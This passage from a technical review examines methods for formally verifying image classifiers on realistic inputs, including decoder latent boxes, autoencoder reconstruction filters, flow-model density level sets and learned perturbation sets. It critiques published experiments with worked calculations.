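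The paper reports proofs, but its appendix lists 25 runs of nnenum as "unknown" and shows no proofs for any tool. Either the table puts proofs in the wrong column or the paper counts inconclusive runs as proofs, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. Even if the proofs are real, they cover only the images that a decoder with a two-number code and 24 hidden neurons can generate, which must be a small part of the variety in clothes.

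### A drone that should not turn sharply

The largest experiment used DroNet, a network with about 475,000 neurons that steers a drone. It predicts a steering angle and the probability of a collision from a 200 by 200 pixel image. Ten properties limit the steering angle according to the predicted probability of collision. For example, if that probability is at most 10%, the steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The limit is 10 degrees for probabilities from 10% to 20%, and it rises to 90 degrees for the highest probabilities.

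The verifiers could not handle networks of this size, so Toledo and colleagues used only PGD, again with five runs per property. Without a decoder, PGD found violations of all ten properties in every run, with images that looked like static. With a VAE's decoder, it found violations in 28 of the 50 runs, covering six properties. With a GAN's generator, it found nine violations of two properties. The images now contained roads, trees and horizons. Their similarity scores were at least 0.42, compared with at most 0.11 for images found without a decoder.

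Violations of two or six properties that show recognisable road scenes are more useful to an engineer than violations of ten that show static. But failing to find a violation of the remaining properties doesn't prove that they hold, and the two generative models gave different results for at least four properties. The VAE's images were blurry, so some of its violations may come from scenes that no camera would record. The GAN's images were sharper but had fewer recognisable road features, so it may have missed scenes that do occur.

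Toledo and colleagues explain that a model must generate only realistic inputs to guarantee that every counterexample is realistic, and must be able to generate all realistic inputs to support a proof. GANs are generally thought to produce sharp images but leave out part of the data, while VAEs are thought to cover more of the data but produce blurrier images. On that view, a GAN is the better choice for finding counterexamples and a VAE for proofs, although neither is guaranteed to meet the corresponding requirement.

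### How many codes a latent box contains

Toledo and colleagues also say that one can choose $c$ so that a proof covers as much of the distribution as one likes, and that $c = 5$ covers 99.99994% of it. That percentage is correct for a single coordinate, but a code has several. They describe the ideal region as a ball of radius $c$, and use the box around it because the tools can't handle a ball.

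Suppose the codes follow the standard bell curve in each of $d$ independent coordinates. The probability that one coordinate lies between $-c$ and $c$ is $2\Phi(c) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the curve's cumulative probability. A code is in the box only if this is true of all its coordinates, so the box contains a share

$$\big(2\Phi(c) - 1\big)^d$$

of the codes. For $c = 3$ and $d = 8$, this is $0.9973^8 \approx 97.9\%$. A code is in the ball if the sum of its squared coordinates is at most $c^2$. For eight coordinates and $c = 3$, the probability of this is

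$$1 - e^{-4.5}\left(1 + 4.5 + \frac{4.5^2}{2} + \frac{4.5^3}{6}\right) \approx 65.8\%$$

The same calculation for other code lengths, always with $c = 3$, gives:

| Numbers in the code | Codes inside the box | Codes inside the ball | Ball's share of the box's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 65.8% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 76% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 512 | 25% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

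With 100 coordinates, a typical code is about 10 from the centre, so a ball of radius 3 contains only about two codes in $10^{34}$.

At $c = 5$, the ball contains 99.84% of the codes for $d = 8$, but only about one in $10^{15}$ for $d = 100$. The box that the tools search contains 99.994% for $d = 100$ and 99.97% for $d = 512$, the size of the drone codes. The claim is therefore badly wrong for a ball and slightly wrong for a box. Code length matters far more at $c = 3$, the value in the main experiment, where a proof over the box for a 512-number code would leave out three quarters of what the decoder normally produces.

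With 100 coordinates, enlarging the box to $c = 3.9$ is enough to include 99% of the codes, but it multiplies the box's volume by $1.3^{100}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$.

Much of a box's volume is in its corners, where codes are rare. With eight coordinates and $c = 3$, a typical code is about 2.8 from the centre, but the corners are 8.5 away. A ball of radius 4.24 would contain 97.9% of codes, the same share as the box, in a quarter of the volume. A proof over the box is still sound, but it covers more than it needs to. A counterexample may come from a corner, where the decoder has had no training, so it could be another false alarm. The length of the counterexample's code is an easy way to check. For instance, only about one random code in 16 million has a length of 7 or more.

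These percentages are for codes drawn from the bell curve, which the codes of real images follow only roughly, so they don't give the share of real images that a proof covers.

### Current verifiers on generator networks

In 2021, Neurify and VeriNet mostly timed out on a decoder with 24 hidden neurons. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and their annual competition now includes several benchmarks that contain a generator.

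The cGAN benchmark uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove or disprove that, when the requested distance and the generator's four random inputs vary within small ranges, the estimate always stays within a slightly wider range around the same central distance. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million weights, and some include a vision transformer. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each settled all 21 queries in 2025, proving nine and finding counterexamples for twelve, while nnenum settled 17 and NNV 16. Ladner and colleagues kept a version of the benchmark with eight networks in the main track in 2026.

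Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, combines a generator that draws the view from an aircraft on a taxiway with a controller that steers the aircraft from that image. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two latent variables for changes in the surroundings. Six tools settled all 60 queries in 2025, and 59 of the results were proofs. In a third benchmark, a generator shears a given digit and passes the image to an MNIST classifier. Three tools settled all 72 queries.

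Sigmoid layers are no longer an obstacle either, since α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support them.

A network with 68 million weights can be manageable because, with so few inputs, branch and bound can split the input region instead of the neurons. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box gives 32 pieces, compared with about $10^{236}$ for a box of 784 pixels. However, the cGAN queries cover only small ranges, and the advantage shrinks quickly as codes get longer. Cutting each side of an eight-dimensional latent box into ten would give 100 million pieces.

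Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid the corners of the latent box. They encode camera images from a driving simulator into codes of eight numbers and group the codes by steering angle. For each group, they take the codes within two standard deviations of the average, find their convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all), and enlarge it slightly to allow for variation. A typical query is whether the controller steers left for every code in the region for left turns.

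α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, in 0.37 to 0.82 seconds each. With new VAEs that were also trained on images with altered brightness or motion blur, it proved 45 of 50 properties. Two of the five failures were for ResNet18, with brightness changes of up to 50%.

For comparison, Parameshwaran and Wang ran four queries on the controllers alone, with bounds on each of the 5,120 pixels. These took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds. The pixel regions contain different images from the latent regions, so the comparison isn't a strict test of speed, but it suggests that reducing the number of inputs can save more time than the decoder's extra layers add.

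Times like these would also make Fijalkow and Gupta's test practical. At half a second per query, checking 10,000 small latent boxes would take less than an hour and a half.

### Which label a generated image should get

Unlike test images, images generated by a decoder don't come with labels. If one decoder generates all ten digits, some codes lie between the 3s and the 8s, and nobody has decided which digit their images show. The verifier still needs an output condition $Q$, which each method obtains differently.

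Toledo and colleagues chose properties that need no label, because they only compare the network's outputs with each other. One of them requires that whenever the classifier outputs "sneaker", the score for sneaker is closer to the score for sandal than to the score for shirt. This is reasonable to expect, but it has little to do with whether the classification is correct. A network could satisfy the property even if it swapped the labels of all sneakers and sandals, and could violate it while correctly recognising a sneaker. The drone properties similarly compare the steering angle with the network's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong.

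The cGAN benchmark uses the requested distance as the label. But the network that estimates the distance was trained together with the generator, so its estimate could match the requested distance even when the image shows the vehicle at a different one.

Parameshwaran and Wang label each region with the range of steering angles that defines it. The simulator's autopilot supplied the angles for training, but their formal definition assigns images to regions by the output of the controller under test. If they followed that definition, the check is partly circular. If the controller steers left at a right-hand bend, the image of the bend goes into the region for left turns, where steering left counts as correct. A proof would show that the controller behaves consistently between the images in a region, but not that it steers the right way.

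Fijalkow and Gupta train one generator per class, which comes closest to providing a real label because each generator learned only from images of its own class. The label is still wrong whenever a generator produces something else, and in their human check about 4% of the digits were unreadable or looked like another digit. A search for errors will tend to pick out these images. If $G_7$ produces a clear 9, a good classifier will label it 9, and the search will report this as a mistake.

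The $\delta$ in their definition allows for a few such images. A query over the whole latent box does not, so if the generator of 7s produces even one 9, the proof fails for a classifier that correctly labels it a 9.

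## Filtering inputs by reconstruction error or probability density

A query over a latent box covers only images that the decoder can draw exactly. A scanned 7 with a slightly rough edge is outside it, even if the decoder can draw almost the same 7. Another approach keeps the pixels as the solver's variables and uses a model of the data only to decide which images count. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, do this with an autoencoder. The property must hold wherever the reconstruction error, the distance between an input and what the autoencoder returns for it, is at most $\varepsilon$:

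$$\text{for all } x:\quad \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x))$$

Filtering by reconstruction error comes from anomaly detection, where a large error suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Toledo and colleagues used the same idea to score counterexamples by how well a VAE reproduced them.

### Two networks in one formula

Xie and colleagues call a network that helps to state a property a specification network. They turn both networks into constraints in the usual way, but the classifier and the autoencoder share the same input variables $x$. If $y$ stands for the class scores and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, a counterexample has to satisfy

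$$y = f(x) \;\wedge\; \hat{x} = D(E(x)) \;\wedge\; |x_j - \hat{x}_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j \;\wedge\; \neg Q(y)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". With ReLU networks and a linear property, a solver such as Marabou can handle all of this. Xie and colleagues only had to extend Marabou's input language and its bookkeeping. As with the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues, the filter is just a further set of conditions on neurons.

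The two-pixel decoder $D(z) = (0.6 + 0.2z,\ 0.3 + 0.2z)$ can illustrate the filter. It draws images in which the first pixel leads by exactly 0.3. Let the encoder be $E(x) = (x_1 + x_2 - 0.9)/0.4$, which finds the closest such image. The reconstruction error is then

$$\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert x_1 - x_2 - 0.3 \rvert$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the filter admits every image in which the first pixel is brighter than the second by between 0.1 and 0.5. The classifier outputs "class 1" when the first pixel is brighter, so it classifies all of these images correctly and the property holds. The proof now covers $(0.6, 0.4)$, which the decoder cannot produce. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the filter also admits images with two equal pixels, and the proof fails.

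The filter in this example can admit images outside the range of the training data, and so can filters that use real autoencoders. If the training codes lay between $-1$ and 1, the first pixel was never brighter than 0.8. But the image $(1, 0.7)$ has code 2 and zero reconstruction error, so the filter admits it however small $\varepsilon$ is.

### The 2,200 tasks

Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of property on MNIST and on ten classes of German traffic signs. Only one kind used an autoencoder, but it accounted for 2,000 of the 2,200 tasks. (The other two compared a classifier with a second network, either a detector for one class or another classifier.) To keep these queries manageable, they shrank the digits to 14 by 14 pixels and the signs to 16 by 16. The classifier and the autoencoder each had one hidden layer of ten neurons.

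The property was that whenever the filter admits an image and the classifier assigns it to class $c$, the classifier's confidence is above a threshold $\delta$. For ten classes, they defined confidence as

$$y_c - \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{j \ne c} y_j$$

They tried ten values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.14 and twenty values of $\delta$ from 1 to 20, and repeated the experiment five times with different networks. Each task had a half-hour time limit. The solver finished all 2,000 tasks and found a counterexample in each.

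Xie and colleagues also ran the digit query without the filter. The counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers could not find one that looked close to the original data. The two counterexamples they print from the filtered query look much more like digits. They judged the images by eye, as in most early work in this field.

The 2,000 counterexamples are weaker evidence than they seem. An image that violates the property at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1$ also violates it at every larger value of either, so for one pair of networks and one class, a single image can be a counterexample at every setting in the grid. The confidence measure can also rate a tie above a clear classification. If two classes tie at 20 and the other eight score 0, the confidence is 18, but a clear digit that scores 5 for its own class and 0 for the rest has a confidence of only 5. The property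 also doesn't require $c$ to be the right class, although Xie and colleagues describe it in words as correct classification with high confidence.

No query with an autoencoder ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues explain that they did not train the networks to satisfy the properties. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the filter gives better counterexamples, but does not show whether the filter can make a false property provable.

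A proof would also be of little use if the filter rejected most real images, and the number of test images that pass is not reported. Very few might pass, because a single badly reproduced pixel is enough for rejection. If the errors on a real digit's 196 pixels were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 37% of real digits would pass at $\varepsilon = 0.14$ and practically none at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Real errors are not independent, and an autoencoder may get the black background exactly right, so the true figures could be much higher. Counting how many held-out images pass would be an easy check.

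### Unfamiliar images with small errors

The filter can also admit images that look nothing like the data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder perfectly reproduces some points at any distance from the training data. Its reconstructions lie on a flat surface that runs through the data and continues forever, like the line in the two-pixel example. A ReLU autoencoder can behave the same way beyond the edge of the data, where moving further out switches no more neurons on or off, so the network is linear there.

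They then looked for such points in an autoencoder with a two-number code, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes and measured how well the autoencoder reproduced each decoded image. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. Any threshold that admitted even one training image would therefore have admitted this one. Similarly, in an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits from the region between the classes had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training digits.

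The problem did not occur in every network. It depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and it sometimes appeared and disappeared during training. In one case, the suspicious region contained slanted 1s that were unusual but valid. A rare weak spot may be tolerable in ordinary anomaly detection, but it matters more in verification because the solver searches the whole input space for an image that passes the filter and violates the property.

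Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 and found that the autoencoder also reproduced 1s well, although its training data contained none. In a second experiment, they trained models on sharp photographs and tested whether damaged photographs had larger errors. The table gives the probability that a damaged photograph has a larger error than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

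| Damage | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Autoencoder with their training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |

Both standard models detected noise almost perfectly, which fits Xie and colleagues' experience that the filter removes static. But the VAE reconstructed blurred photographs more accurately than sharp ones. Under the strongest blur, its mean squared error was about a ninth of that on clean images, presumably because smooth pictures are easier to reproduce.

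Yamaç and colleagues train with a slightly damaged copy of each image, rewarding reconstructions close to the clean original and penalising those too close to the damaged copy. This helps a great deal on average, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of damage sampled during training, and a solver can search for inputs outside that range.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which a model with too little capacity keeps only the features that all the classes share, so it reproduces valid images badly. This is worse for verification than a false alarm, because a proof can succeed without covering the valid images that the filter rejects.

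*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that inspecting a counterexample, even a false alarm, can reveal whether the classifier or the model of the data is at fault, and where the model needs more training. A successful proof provides no image to inspect. Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data from the classifier, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't share the same systematic errors.

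### Flow models

Reconstruction error is not a probability, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular share of the data. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) replaces the autoencoder with a flow model, which assigns a probability density to every input.

A flow model is an invertible network $F$ that turns a code $z$ into an image $x$. Every image has exactly one code, $F^{-1}(x)$, with as many numbers as the image has pixels. Training chooses the weights so that the codes of real images follow a simple distribution, called the base distribution, with a known density $p_B$.

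To get the density of an image, one has to allow for the way $F$ stretches space. If $F$ spreads a small cloud of codes over twice the volume, the density there halves. The stretching factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian $J_F$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$. This gives the change-of-variables formula:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_B(z)}{\lvert \det J_F(z) \rvert}, \qquad z = F^{-1}(x)$$

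A density level set contains all the inputs whose density exceeds a threshold $t$. For most flows it has a complicated shape even in terms of the codes, because the flow stretches some regions more than others. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore use only layers whose determinant is a constant $\kappa$, so that a code with higher density always gives an image with higher density.

Their other choice is the base distribution. In a Laplace distribution with $d$ independent coordinates, the density is

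$$p_B(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-|z_i|} = 2^{-d} e^{-\lVert z \rVert_1}$$

where the L1 norm $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Putting this into the formula gives

$$p(x) > t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lVert F^{-1}(x) \rVert_1 < r, \qquad r = -\ln\!\left(t\,\kappa\,2^d\right)$$

The level set contains exactly the images whose codes lie in an L1 ball of radius $r$. This ball is a diamond in two dimensions, and linear inequalities can describe it in any number of dimensions. The more common Gaussian base would give a Euclidean ball, which linear inequalities can't describe exactly.

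A user can choose $r$ so that the level set has a given probability. The flow then goes in front of the classifier, as a decoder would, and the verifier checks every code in the ball. Since each image has exactly one code, this is the same as checking every image in the level set.

### A coupling layer with two numbers

The main building block is the additive coupling layer. It leaves some coordinates unchanged and shifts the others by an amount that depends on the unchanged ones. For example:

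$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = z_2 + 2\max(0, z_1)$$

The code $(1, 0.5)$ becomes the image $(1, 2.5)$. To go back, one reads off $z_1 = 1$, computes the same shift of 2 and subtracts it, which gives $z_2 = 0.5$. The shift can come from any ReLU network, because the network itself never has to be inverted. The Jacobian is

$$J_F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = 2 \text{ if } z_1 > 0 \text{ and } 0 \text{ if } z_1 < 0$$

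and its determinant is 1 in both cases.

The diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 1$ contains about 26% of the codes. The layer moves its right-hand corner from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$ and leaves the other three corners where they are. The resulting bent shape has the same area as the diamond and contains the densest 26% of the images. The image $(1, 0)$ is now outside, because its code, $(1, -2)$, has an L1 norm of 3.

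If the layer also multiplied $z_2$ by $1 + \max(0, z_1)$, the determinant would no longer be constant, and the diamond would no longer give the densest images. For example, the code $(0.5, 0)$ has a density of 0.152 and the code $(-0.6, 0)$ has a density of 0.137. But the layer would stretch space by a factor of 1.5 at the first code, so the density of its image would be 0.101, lower than that of the second code's image.

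A full model stacks several coupling layers that shift different coordinates, with invertible linear layers in between.

Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that a flow with constant stretching cannot approximate every distribution, and that its density has exactly as many peaks as the base distribution. The Laplace base has one peak, so if plain and barred sevens form two separate groups, the model has to connect them through images with fairly high density. Each level set is also in one piece, because the flow is continuous and maps a ball onto it. Any level set that contains both kinds of seven therefore contains a continuous path of images from one to the other, and some of those images may be malformed.

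### The digit experiments

Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank MNIST images to 10 by 10 pixels and trained a separate flow for each digit, with three coupling layers of 100 neurons. The classifiers had one to 15 layers and around 90% accuracy.

Abu Zaid and colleagues first used Marabou to look for images that the classifier labels 7 or 8 with a confidence below a threshold, measured in the same odd way as before. Without a flow, the counterexamples were noise. When they restricted the search to the level set with a probability of 1%, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8. They also searched the less likely images for overconfident answers, leaving out the most extreme 1%. They found strange but recognisable digits that the classifier labelled reasonably and with high confidence. They count this as a fault, although high confidence may be acceptable for a readable 9.

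To measure speed they needed properties that hold, since a search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. They chose part of the 1% level set for the digit 0 and proved that the classifier labels every image in it 0. They compared Marabou with ERAN, a tool based on abstract interpretation, on a laptop:

- With deeper classifiers, the run times of both tools grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN, but both finished within seconds.
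- With larger regions, Marabou's time rose steeply. It reached the limit of 200 seconds on a region for which ERAN found a proof in about 20 milliseconds.

These are proofs about realistic inputs of a kind that Xie and colleagues never obtained. But the proofs cover only part of the 1% set, because ERAN's method represents regions as zonotopes (shapes made by adding line segments together), and an L1 ball in 100 dimensions is not a zonotope. Abu Zaid and colleagues don't say how much of the set the regions contained.

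### How much a 1% level set leaves out

Even a proof for the whole 1% set would leave 99% of the modelled distribution unchecked. A larger radius would cover more. With a Laplace base and 100 coordinates, the L1 norm of a random code is usually between 80 and 120, and the radius for each level set follows from its distribution:

| Probability of the level set | Radius of the L1 ball |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78 |
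| 50% | 100 |
| 99% | 125 |

Going from 1% to 99% increases the radius by only 60% but multiplies the volume by about $2 \times 10^{20}$. Marabou was already timing out inside the smallest of these balls.

Proofs for part of a ball may cover almost nothing. Suppose the region is a cube around the origin, which is the simplest zonotope. The largest such cube that fits inside the 1% ball has $|z_i| \le 0.78$ for every coordinate. A random code meets all 100 of these conditions with a probability of

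$$\left(1 - e^{-0.78}\right)^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{-27}$$

The cube would still contain infinitely many images and the proof would be correct, but in practice the flow would never produce any of them.

As with the latent box, the percentages are shares of the model's distribution, not of real digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues compared the L1 norms of real digits' codes with the base distribution and found a poor match at the low end, where the 1% set lies. Because the model is invertible, the share of real digits in the ball is still easy to measure by computing the codes of held-out digits and counting how many lie inside it.

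*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require choosing a level set. The method divides the input space, identifies regions where the output is safe or unsafe, and adds up the probabilities of each kind. If the safe regions had a total probability of 95% and the unsafe ones 2%, the network would be safe on between 95% and 98% of inputs. For a classifier with a few errors, these bounds are more useful than a failed proof, but dividing a 100-dimensional space is likely to be difficult.

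### Whether the densest images are typical

In high dimensions, the inputs with the highest probability density are not the ones that usually occur, although Abu Zaid and colleagues call the 1% set the most typical images. The density of codes is highest at the origin, but random codes almost never fall near it. *StressDream* (2026) notes this for a high-dimensional Gaussian.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) report that a model of Fashion-MNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although nobody had ever seen it generate one. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data. They therefore recommend rejecting inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density.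 For a flow with constant stretching and a Laplace base, this would mean keeping the codes whose L1 norm is close to $d$, which form a shell rather than a ball.

Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, also assign high densities to smooth, simple images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) steered these models towards high densities and got blank images, blurred images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its density. A smooth, simple picture can therefore pass a density filter as easily as it passes the VAE's reconstruction filter.

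For the small digits, the corners of the ball are probably a bigger problem than its centre. A random code from the 1% set has an L1 norm of about 75, not far below the usual 100, so its image should look fairly normal. But the ball also contains a code with one coordinate at 78 and the rest at 0. In a Laplace distribution, a coordinate that large has a probability of about $10^{-34}$, and the largest of 100 coordinates is normally around 5, so the flow has had no training near such a code.

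Abu Zaid and colleagues ran into this problem. They report that solvers tend to return extreme points of the region, and that the images there were often unlike any digit, even in the 1% set. To address this, they use a different base distribution, in which the L1 norm is log-normal with a median of about 2.7 regardless of the number of pixels. The samples they show from its corners look better, but the corner of the new 1% set is still about 31 times as far out as an average coordinate, compared with 78 times for the Laplace base. They conclude that the calibration of level sets has received too little attention.

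Another difficulty, described in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025), is that training can raise a flow's densities by inflating the determinant, so that the dense part of the base distribution corresponds to only a tiny part of the data. Penalising extreme determinants during training remedies this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines the two kinds of filter, which might help where one is weak, but a solver would then have to handle both conditions.

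### Comparing the four regions

The queries differ in size as well as content. A latent box can have very few inputs, such as the five in the cGAN benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. A reconstruction filter keeps every pixel as an input, and a flow needs a code as long as the image, which is 784 numbers for a full-sized digit.

| Region | What it admits | What it misses | What it costs |
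|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel box around an image or prototype | Every small change to the pixels, including static | Shifted, slanted or differently written digits | No extra network, but every pixel is an input |
| Latent box | Only images the decoder can draw, including malformed ones from the corners | Real images the decoder can't draw exactly, and codes outside the box | The decoder's neurons, but few inputs if the code is short |
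| Reconstruction filter | Images the autoencoder reproduces well, including some unlike the data | Real images with even one badly reproduced pixel | The neurons of the encoder and decoder, with every pixel as an input; tested on up to 16 by 16 pixels |
| Density level set | Images with a high density under the flow, including malformed ones from the corners | All less dense images, which at 1% means 99% of the modelled distribution | The flow's neurons and a code as long as the image; tested on 10 by 10 pixels |

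## Certifying realistic changes to a single image

A latent box, a reconstruction filter and a density level set all require a model of every realistic input. Checking realistic changes to a single image requires only a model of how images change. For example, the check could be whether a classifier gives the same answer for a real photograph of a traffic sign if fog comes in, the light fades or the camera moves to one side. The photograph is already labelled, so the correct answer is known as long as the change preserves the label.

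### Learning what a change looks like

Few realistic changes have a simple formula, but it is often possible to collect examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, each an original $x$ and a changed version $\tilde{x}$. They train a generator $g$ that takes the original and a short code $z$ and returns a changed image. The learned perturbation set of $x$ contains everything the generator makes from codes up to a chosen length:

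$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The generator is the decoder of a conditional VAE, which receives the original image along with the latent code. It therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the scene from the code alone, and Wong and Kolter say that this avoids the usual blur of VAEs.

A learned set can leave out real changes or include unrealistic ones. To test for omissions, Wong and Kolter search the set for the closest match to a changed image and measure the difference between the two. They prove that the training loss limits this error, but note that VAEs may not reach the loss at which the limit becomes tight. For 12 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 photographs, including fog and blur, the mean error was 0.005. If this is a squared error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 7% of the brightness range, so the real foggy photograph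 is near the set but not in it. They judge the realism of the set mostly by looking at samples.

The same test helps to choose the radius. Half of the real changes to CIFAR-10 images had codes within 3.9 of the centre, and three quarters had codes within 10.2. When Wong and Kolter attacked classifiers with codes within 10.2 of the centre, an ordinary classifier labelled 10.1% of test images correctly and one trained against such attacks labelled 55.6% correctly, though these accuracies were measured under attack rather than proven.

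### Proofs along a line between two codes

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) uses a much smaller region to get proofs, the straight line between two latent codes. The two codes are encodings of a portrait and its mirror image. With a good autoencoder, decoding the points along the line shows the same head turning from one side to the other. The property to be proved is that a second network, which detects attributes such as "bald" or "young", gives the same answer throughout the turn.

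Ordinary abstract interpretation fails here because it usually encloses the images in a convex shape, one without dents. Any convex shape that contains both portraits also contains their pixel average, a double exposure for which the detector may give any answer. Mirman and colleagues therefore follow the line itself. A ReLU layer bends a line only where a neuron switches on or off, so they cut the line at those points and track each straight piece exactly. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so they replace groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes, which loses a little precision.

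Their decoder had 74,128 neurons and their detector 24,676. For 32 of the 40 attributes, they proved that the detector's prediction stays the same along the whole turn. When a prediction changes, the method bounds the share of the line on which it holds. When they gradually added a moustache to a face, the prediction for "no beard" held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Both bounds are proven, whereas sampling would give only an estimate.

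In *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021), Mirman, Hägele and colleagues call the verifier GenProve. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su treat a wider range of changes as directions in a latent space.

The result still depends on the decoder. If the decoder outputs the same frontal face for every code on the line, the detector passes without being tested on any turned heads.

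### Taking the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, use a latent space without sending anything through a decoder. (An LVM, or latent variable model, is any model that generates data from codes, such as a VAE.) They split the classifier into its first layers $\varphi$, which turn an image into a list of features, and its remaining layers $T$, which turn the features into class scores. After $\varphi$ they attach an encoding head $h$, which turns the features into a latent code as long as the feature list, so the code of an image $x$ is $h(\varphi(x))$. They train the head together with a decoder, usually as a VAE.

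The encoding head has to be invertible, so that every code corresponds to exactly one list of features. For a set of codes $Z$ around the image $x$, the verifier checks

$$\text{for all } z \in Z:\quad \arg\max_i T\big(h^{-1}(z)\big)_i = F(x)$$

The proof runs backwards through the encoding head and forwards through the end of the classifier. The decoder helps to organise the latent space during training and later draws the counterexamples, but the verifier doesn't use it. A decoder that produces blurry images therefore can't change the result for a given set of codes, and a deep decoder adds no computation to the proof.

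The proof also covers any new photograph $x'$ whose code lies in $Z$, because $h^{-1}$ returns exactly the features that the classifier computes for $x'$. With a decoder in front of the classifier, the proof would cover only the decoder's approximation of $x'$. Checking whether a photograph's code lies in $Z$ requires running part of the network on it, as with the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues.

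Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of set:

- **Segment:** the codes on a path between the codes of two images, such as a face and its mirror image.
- **Axis:** the codes that differ from the image's code only in coordinates trained to represent a particular change, such as rotation or glasses.
- **Region:** all codes whose every coordinate is within $\varepsilon$ of the image's code.

They compared their method with the decoder-in-front approach on a network that classifies faces by gender. Each of the 100 Segment queries was a check of whether the network's answer stays the same as the head turns.

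| Method | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder in front | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder in front | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder in front | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Encoding head, 32-number code | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Encoding head, 392-number code | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

A longer code means an earlier split, so the verifier has to check more of the classifier. Any number of layers can come before the split. For larger classifiers of traffic signs and rendered 3D objects, the method proved between 92% and 96% of queries.

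The method is clearly faster, but its higher number of proofs doesn't show that the classifier is more robust than the decoder-based results suggest, because the methods check different things. Hanspal and Lomuscio found that a single-layer encoding head was enough for good reconstructions. If that layer is purely linear, a straight line between two codes corresponds to the straight line between the two images' features, whatever the head has learned, so the autoencoder has no influence on a Segment query. Their design also allows an invertible activation function, which would make the line curved. If the layer is purely linear and only a linear layer of the classifier comes after the split, every point between two ends with the same label must also have that label. The fastest version in the table has only 64 activations to check, so it may not be far from this trivial case.

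The proof covers a real half-turned image only if the image's code is on the line. Hanspal and Lomuscio tested this for traffic signs, clothes and 3D objects by making images with intermediate amounts of the change. The codes of these images were closer to the line than in an untrained latent space, but not on it. Since a line has no thickness, the proof strictly speaking covers the two original images and practically no others.

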